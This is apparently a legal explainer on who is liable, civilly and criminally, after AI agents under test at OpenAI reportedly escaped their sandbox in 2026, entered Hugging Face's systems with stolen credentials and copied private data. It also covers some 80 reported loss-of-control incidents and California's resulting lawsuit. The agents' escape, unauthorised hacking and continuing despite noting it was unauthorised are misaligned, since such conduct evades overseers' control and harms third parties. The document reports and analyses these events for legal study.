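| Staff have already seen agents reach the internet | 5 percentage points | $50 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
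| A remote chance of disaster | 0.001 percentage points | $50 billion | $500,000 | Yes |

The first two rows involve the same test and the same monitoring. Only the developer's information has changed, and with it the answer.

Nobody has reliable real-world figures for P. Without an exact figure, a court can still calculate the break-even point, which is the cost of monitoring (B) divided by the loss (L), and decide only whether monitoring would have reduced the risk by more than that. If monitoring costs $400,000 and the loss is $50 million, the break-even point is 0.8 percentage points. But if one credible expert estimates a reduction of 0.1 points and another estimates 5, the expected saving is either $50,000 or $2.5 million, and the two estimates lead to opposite verdicts.

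A careful planner might give both experts equal weight rather than treat an unknown probability as zero. The average reduction is 2.55 points and the expected saving is $1.275 million, so the planner would pay for the monitoring. In court, however, the claimant has the burden of proof, so a jury that can't tell which expert is right must find for the developer. The problem is worse for disasters. If the loss is $50 billion, the break-even point is 1 in 125,000, and no expert can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million for an event that has never happened.

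Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. They look at how much the precaution would have cost and what other companies do, but AI safety still has few settled practices to compare with. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. The safety frameworks that California requires may provide a better benchmark, since a developer that breaks its own published rules will struggle to argue that those rules were unreasonable.

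### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

California's AB 316 mainly stops defendants from arguing that an AI agent was an independent wrongdoer and that nobody else is therefore responsible, an argument courts might have rejected anyway. It creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation or blame other parties. In a Californian claim over the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents chose to attack. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the attack, that better monitoring would not have stopped it, or that the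 law doesn't compensate the loss.

### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, in some cases even if it was careful. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when an item departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. A design defect affects every item made to that design. The claimant usually proves it by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, though courts in some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning.

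These categories don't fit trained models well. A trained model has no blueprint to depart from, and showing that a better design was possible may require experts to explain how different training would have changed the model's behaviour. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that systems can change after release, so a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later.

Courts haven't agreed on whether software is a product or a service, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the question. If it is a service, ordinary negligence applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could proceed with a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer over her son's suicide. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

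Product liability also depends on somebody selling or distributing the product. Ramakrishnan points out that it therefore won't cover many harms from internal use, stolen models or models released for free. Even if courts everywhere decided that AI is a product, a claim over the unreleased model behind most of the July attack would probably fail.

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would settle the first of these problems by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Hawley asked why AI should be treated differently from a defective toy car that injures a child (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private claimants, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General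 could sue over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects.

Under the bill, a claimant could prove a bad design by showing either that a reasonable alternative existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable" (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The second option would help when nobody outside the company knows enough to describe an alternative. But the bill's strictest ground for liability covers defects present when a system is deployed, so it fits a commercial chatbot much better than a model that stays in the laboratory. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

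A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft expressly includes financial harm. This would remove the obstacle of the economic loss rule.

### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and expressly covers AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older model stays under the previous rules unless an update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as new.

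Under the directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

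Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it. A developer that has published research on agents escaping from tests will find this defence hard to use.

None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover the copying of a company's data. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

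Companies seeking compensation must bring a claim based on fault. A second EU directive, the AI Liability Directive, was supposed to make such claims easier. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault claims over AI still depend on the separate laws of 27 member states.

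### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The law on tigers is harsher than Nelson's comparison suggests. Under judge-made common law, the owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Courts apply the same rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The claimant must generally show that the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care.

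One argument for putting frontier AI in this class is that negligence law controls how carefully a company acts but hardly affects how often. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason both to make dangerous tests safer and to run fewer of them. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says courts are unlikely to classify AI this way if they see it as socially useful.

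Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer may withhold a model that would do more good than harm if it must pay for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help thousands of organisations defend themselves, many of which pay the developer nothing. Negligence lets a court weigh the benefits to everyone. The objection is strong for useful public models but weaker for a badly contained experiment, which does little for outsiders.

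Legislators could impose strict liability by statute. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both features would matter to a company like Hugging Face, which had not asked for the agents' services and would no longer have to prove what OpenAI should have done differently. The draft's practical value would depend on whether it covers financial loss and unreleased models. It had not been introduced in the House, but Democrats won both chambers in November and were preparing legislation on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer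 Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a narrower rule in a model bill for states. Developers would be strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, and victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. A developer that releases its model weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's versions of the model.

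### Agents as employees

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers pay for the torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying this rule to AI agents would let a victim sue the company behind an agent without investigating how the company trained or supervised it.

The rule has a gap for AI agents because it requires the employee to have committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable, but it would then need a standard of reasonable behaviour for software that outperforms most people at hacking and makes mistakes no person would make. Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than staff, partly because an agent's risk tolerance may be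 quite different from that of the business using it.

Existing law already makes businesses pay for some of their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow situations, and the passenger's loss qualified because he was a customer who had relied on the airline's information.

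Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies help build and run an agent. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The model's developer, the company that turned the model into an agent, the cloud provider that ran it and the user all contributed in some way.

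According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers may never hear about the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible to its regulator, but give suppliers a share of the responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. For a private claim, this suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most easily. For example, a hospital that gives a scheduling agent access to medical records the agent doesn't need has made its own mistake, even if the model is also flawed.

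### Contracts that move the bill

Suppliers can shift much of the cost to their customers before anything goes wrong. Business software contracts often cap what the supplier owes and may require the customer to reimburse the supplier for other people's claims. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for its agent, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the agent causes a loss of $5 million, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the model caused the entire loss.

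An injured patient never signed that contract and can still sue the developer. But if the hospital has agreed to reimburse the developer, the hospital pays in the end, and the developer loses much of its financial reason to fix the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would void such clauses between businesses. The AI LEAD Act also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" (congress.wiki, 2025), and the EU directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

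### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant can't pay. The American nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s, and some lawyers see its solution as a model for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor must buy private insurance coverage, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common pool, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators aren't liable for anything above that, and Congress decides what to do.

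Insurance could also make developers more careful, because an insurer can inspect a company's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. But the insurer first has to estimate the risk, and experts at a Washington panel in October doubted that it could. The technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities, as Keith (2026) reports in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*. Fire insurers can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums on thousands of others, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

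A common pool would suit AI less well than nuclear power because the United States has dozens of reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. A cap on liability, which made nuclear power insurable, would also protect AI companies from the full cost of the worst disasters.

### Does liability make developers more careful?

The case for liability is that companies prevent harm when they expect to pay for it. Liability gives the developer, which knows most about its own models, a reason to find out which precautions work, so officials don't have to know in advance. Calo argues that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

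The threat of liability deters a company less when the possible loss exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $50 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million because it can lose no more than its assets. It has no financial reason to spend $10 million to remove the risk, though society would gain five times that amount. Strict liability wouldn't change this calculation, because the developer still couldn't pay more than it owns.

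Proving fault is easier than it may seem. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan would let a jury do the same whenever a model clearly malfunctions. Claimants would then spend less on experts, and developers would have more reason to settle.

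He is more worried about liability's effect on research. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence against itself, as in the invented monitoring example, where the company became careless only after its staff had learned of the danger. Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known, but an outsider may struggle to prove what an investigation would have found. In August, OpenAI published a detailed account of the warnings it had missed. If claimants quote that account in court, lawyers for OpenAI and its competitors may advise against publishing others like it.

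Some legislators would reward developers for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems to serve clients, according to congress.wiki (2025). To qualify, a developer must publish information about its system and its known failures, and the protection does not cover reckless or intentional wrongdoing. The bill would encourage openness and ease fears that lawsuits will keep useful products off the market, but some patients and clients would lose good claims against developers.

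Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but concludes that it isn't enough on its own, and that government bodies or independent experts must check developers' work before harm occurs. The July attack supports his view over Bessent's. OpenAI's mistakes could have led to something much worse, but ordinary damages are based only on the harm that occurred, and Hugging Face's losses were trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Weil has proposed punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for cases in which a developer caused limited harm but risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. A court would then have to estimate the probability of that catastrophe, which courts also lack when they apply the Hand formula.

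## Can anyone be prosecuted for what an AI agent did?

Under current American law, prosecutors would struggle to convict a company whose AI agent broke into someone's computers without being told to. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes intentional break-ins, and an agent's aims don't count as its developer's intent. The case would be stronger if the company's employees knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. A bill in the US Senate would make it a crime to develop an agent capable of hacking if the developer doesn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Italy already has a comparable offence, but only for AI systems in sensitive uses.

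### What the CFAA prohibits

The CFAA covers practically every computer connected to the internet. These are its most relevant offences:

| Offence | State of mind about the break-in | State of mind about the result | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None required | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit, for example |
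| Fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Included in the intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Damage by sending code or commands | Knowingly sending them | Intent to cause damage | 10 years |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Other damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None required | 1 year |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so prosecutors could easily show that the access was unauthorised. In 2021 the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, and these agents plainly had no permission to enter. They also copied private data, so the first offence in the table fits their conduct best.

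Prosecutors would have difficulty proving intent. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the first offence because it did not want to punish mistaken or careless access. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread between computers much faster than he had expected and disabled machines across the United States. He said he had meant no damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI's situation differs because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried, though badly, to keep its agents off the internet.

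Victims can also bring a civil claim under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts towards that sum, so Hugging Face could avoid the rule that blocks most negligence claims for purely financial loss. But it would still have to prove a violation of the Act, including the required intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't use it against a developer that was merely careless.

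### Why the agent's aims are not the company's intent

Some of the agents wrote that they were attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised. If an employee had written that and carried on, prosecutors would have excellent evidence. Since a 1909 Supreme Court ruling, federal courts have held companies criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's state of mind then counts as the company's.

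No such rule exists for software. According to Dickinson Wright, a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't excuse itself by blaming the program, and a court may well treat the break-in as something the company did. Whether the company intended it is a separate question. If a parked car rolls into a neighbour's garage because its brake failed, the owner has to deal with the damage but did not intentionally enter the garage.

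Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intention to the company behind it. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the hacking law, but legislators would have to add another rule before the company could be punished for it.

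Prosecutors have a much easier case when a person orders an attack. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit an act that would be a crime, even if the one who carries it out is innocent. Someone who tells an agent to steal from a bank's customers can therefore be prosecuted for the theft. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered or wanted the July 2026 attack.

### If the company knew of earlier escapes

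OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and the company went on testing. This would be legally reckless if the people responsible consciously took a substantial and unjustified risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA is a poor fit, though, because it mentions recklessness only in connection with the consequences of a break-in, and a company can recklessly let an agent escape without intending it to enter anyone's computer. According to Keith, panellists in Washington in October noted that recklessness is enough under some other criminal statutes, but warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer.

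Prosecutors could also try to prove wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An engineer who suspects that agents are inside another company's servers and switches off the logs to avoid finding out would meet this test. Misjudging an alert would not be enough, and on the published facts, OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June looks like a misjudgement. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so the defence could argue that it doesn't satisfy a statute that requires intent.

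What OpenAI knew is open to argument, because different teams had seen different warning signs. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury add together what several bank employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining the innocent knowledge of separate people. Even combined, the warnings from May to early July show only that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face.

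The analysis changes once a responsible person knows about a particular break-in. Suppose a manager learns on Tuesday that an agent has entered a hospital's servers, and leaves it running until Friday because the test is producing useful results. Prosecutors could then argue that from Tuesday the manager was intentionally using the agent to stay in the servers, for the company's benefit. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. If so, nobody there knowingly let the agents continue the attack.

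OpenAI would have more trouble using that defence for a later attack. Criminal law often treats a result as intended if the defendant was practically certain it would follow. Each time a developer sees its agents break out and then runs similar agents behind the same barriers, it comes closer to that standard. It still has a defence if it made real repairs and believed they would work.

### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

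In September 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a congressional hearing that AI systems attacking on their own were "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who had created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish someone who had lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered and distributed. His answer does not cover the situation at OpenAI, where a lawful developer's model attacked a company and no criminal was involved.

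Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a presidential order in June, before the attack, had told the department to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents for harmful purposes.

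The FBI had not announced any investigation into the break-ins when the Associated Press report appeared in late September. As of 9 November, Dickinson Wright listed two lawsuits against OpenAI, both civil. The lack of an FBI announcement is weak evidence that no criminal investigation exists. The Justice Department normally neither confirms nor denies its investigations, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement in July.

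### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it in the Senate. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal in November. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes. The news site MeriTalk describes three main provisions.

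The bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that the operator intended a break-in. MeriTalk's wording describes the agent as reckless, although an agent has no state of mind in law. Hawley instead wrote in a Washington Post article, quoted by MeriTalk, that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". A hospital that carefully set up an agent which then behaved wildly would be innocent under Hawley's version, but might be guilty if a court judged only the agent's conduct.

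**The developer's offence.** A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Reason to know" is broader than Hawley's own description, which covered companies that *know* what their agents can do, and would prevent a developer from protecting itself by not testing. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing in July that its agent could hack, because it was running a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. The dispute would have been over whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable.

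The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA, although the act currently gives state attorneys general no such role. A court can act on such a request faster than a jury can reach a verdict, which would be useful while agents are still active.

The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so the new offences could not apply to the attack on Hugging Face.

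### Objections to the bill

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative news site, compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay because robbers used one of its cars to get away. This is a fair point about misuse, but nobody was misusing the AI agent in the July attack. It acted on its own while its developer was testing it.

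A better objection is that the bill could send people to prison for something they neither intended nor knew about. American law sometimes allows punishment without intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. But he was fined only $250. Courts are much less willing to convict someone without proof of a guilty mind when the penalty is severe, and Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Punishing people for what they merely had reason to know is easier to defend when the penalty is a fine on the company than when it is prison for a manager.

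RedState also predicts a chilling effect on American companies competing with China. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, most of the Republicans shared that concern, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Safety research could also suffer, because developers let a model try to hack, often without its usual safeguards, to find out whether it can. The bill would not ban such tests, but a cautious lawyer might advise against running them until courts had decided what "reasonable safeguards" means. Congress could reduce this risk by defining safe conditions for tests. The Justice Department did something similar in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research.

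Hawley replies that developers would pay more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable. He also objects to companies warning that their products may be out of control while refusing responsibility for the harm. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, agreed that hacking laws could fall short because their intent requirement was written with human offenders in mind. But he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

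### Italy's new offences

Italy avoids the question of what the AI system or its developer wanted by punishing people who leave out safety measures. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, added Article 437-bis to the criminal code, directly after an offence of omitting precautions against workplace accidents. It applies to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) sets out the penalties:

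| Conduct | Prison term if it endangers life or safety | Prison term if it endangers state security |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately omitting required technical safety measures, or human oversight | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Unlawfully altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The first offence also covers gross negligence, for which the sentence is reduced by a sixth to a third, according to Libero's *Arriva il reato di intelligenza artificiale insicura*. A business that uses a high-risk system commits an offence only if it intentionally omits human oversight and danger follows. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* points out that prosecutors need not wait for an injury. A hospital that lets a system rank emergency patients and deliberately has nobody check the results could be guilty before any patient is hurt.

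Companies can be liable too, if someone commits the offence in their interest or to their advantage. The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas", or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million at the usual value of a quota. A court can also suspend licences or bar the company from public contracts. It can't close the business down, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia*.

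The article may have little effect at first. It punishes the omission of *required* technical measures, and the EU has postponed most of its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, a developer can argue that the measures were not required, though the part on human oversight may be easier to apply. Even after that date, the article would probably not cover an attack like July's, because a laboratory hacking test is not a high-risk use and copying a company's data doesn't normally endanger life. The Hawley-Murphy bill is broader on this point because it would require only damage or loss from hacking.

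## What legal action has been taken over the 2026 incidents?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so it avoids the main obstacles to a compensation claim or a prosecution. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five AI companies under one of the laws California is using. Hugging Face isn't a party to either lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission and a US senator have also opened investigations.

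### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed protections from its models, broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped.

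The complaint also says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's August report instead says its own staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. The two accounts are compatible if the state is referring to Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July. The order matters because the state's case rests partly on poor monitoring, and OpenAI looks slightly better if it discovered its agents' break-in itself.

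OpenAI reportedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number also depends on what OpenAI and the state count as loss of control, which experts define in different ways. An agent that reached the internet and did nothing there might count the same as one that stole data. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Detrow and Myrow (2026) report that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had found no other incident as severe as the one in July.

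In reply, the state cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. The complaint describes access to non-public data on Australian government websites. The incident supports the state's argument that the danger extends beyond one company in the AI industry. California's consumer law can cover harm to people elsewhere if the wrongful conduct took place in California, where OpenAI is headquartered, but the court can't enforce Australian law.

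Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The office announced a formal inquiry in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. It could have given those briefings and still withheld documents that investigators wanted.

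### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it protects consumers as well as competitors. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. When the attorney general sues, he does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money, so the claim is much easier to bring than one for ordinary fraud.

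The state still has to identify statements that were misleading when OpenAI made them. A promise of constant oversight is specific enough to check against the company's logs, but a general commitment to safety is harder to disprove. OpenAI could argue that customers would have understood such a commitment as an aspiration, or as describing its products and not its experiments.

A practice can be "unfair" without being deceptive. Courts have used several tests for unfairness, and one weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. Testing whether a model can hack has obvious benefits, because a developer that doesn't know may release a dangerous model. The state will therefore have a stronger case if it challenges the poor containment rather than the testing itself.

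California seeks the legal maximum of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted each communication separately. Any penalty will therefore depend more on how many people OpenAI misled than on how many times its agents escaped.

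### How public nuisance works

A public nuisance is something that interferes with a right shared by the whole community. For example, if a company blocks one family's driveway, the family has a private dispute with it, but if it blocks a highway, the authorities can have the obstruction removed. California's Civil Code requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people, though it need not affect them all equally.

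The state must prove its nuisance claim in several steps:

1. OpenAI's conduct interfered with a right that belongs to the public.
2. It affected a considerable number of people.
3. The interference was substantial, and it was unreasonable because the harm outweighed the social value of the conduct.
4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

If the state succeeds, the court can order abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. Abatement deals with a continuing danger and doesn't compensate people for past losses, so Hugging Face would receive nothing from it except perhaps some protection against another attack.

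The first step is the weakest part of California's case. The right to keep intruders off Hugging Face's servers belongs to Hugging Face alone, and a series of break-ins at separate organisations may amount only to a series of private wrongs. The state answers that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This makes the case about a risk to everyone, an approach with some old support. Courts have sometimes treated a carelessly kept store of gunpowder in a town as a public nuisance before it exploded. A judge can see how close gunpowder is to houses, but to judge how likely OpenAI's next test is to harm the public, the court would need a probability estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

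Two cases about harmful products show how widely courts differ. In the first, ten California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint, which poisons children who swallow its dust or flakes. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The court held them responsible even though they had stopped selling the paint decades earlier and had no control over the houses, but it limited their responsibility to houses built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

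In 2019, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay Oklahoma $465 million over opioid painkillers, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the judgment in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products, that the case involved no public right, and that the company had no control over the drugs after selling them. The judges also feared that a broader rule would make manufacturers liable for almost any social problem linked to their goods.

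California's courts don't have to follow Oklahoma's, and part of the Oklahoma reasoning would help Bonta anyway. OpenAI hadn't sold the research model to anyone. It was running the agents itself and could have shut them down, so it can't argue that the danger arose after the product left its control. The lead paint case helps the state argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, because its employees had seen agents reach the internet in May, but it helps less with proving harm. Lead paint was in a very large number of homes and had a well-understood effect on children, whereas OpenAI's agents are known to have entered a limited number of systems without injuring anybody.

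States have begun to use nuisance law against AI in other contexts. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges public nuisance in its suit over ChatGPT and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. That case concerns harm to users from a product on the market, so a ruling may not settle whether a failed laboratory test can be a nuisance.

### Why the state didn't rely on its AI law

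The heading of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public authorities act against nuisances, but not SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would be especially useful here, because breaking a policy that was part of the company's published safety framework would also violate SB 53.

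The state has good reasons not to centre its case on SB 53. It is doubtful whether the July attack was reportable under the act, and Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models as well as impose penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 doesn't prescribe either in detail.

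An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework that the developer wrote. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In the model's system card, its published safety report, OpenAI had treated it as the company's first with a "High" level of hacking ability. The dispute concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for each level of risk. OpenAI denied the violation and said that its safety report had only clarified ambiguous wording in the framework.

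The group couldn't sue under SB 53 itself. OpenAI's answer shows a weakness in that law. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't expressly apply that rule to safety frameworks, so a developer has some reason to keep its promises vague. The Unfair Competition Law makes vagueness less useful, since a vague promise can still mislead the public.

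### What a judge could order

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery may matter sooner, because the public has so far had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts. Myrow points out that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

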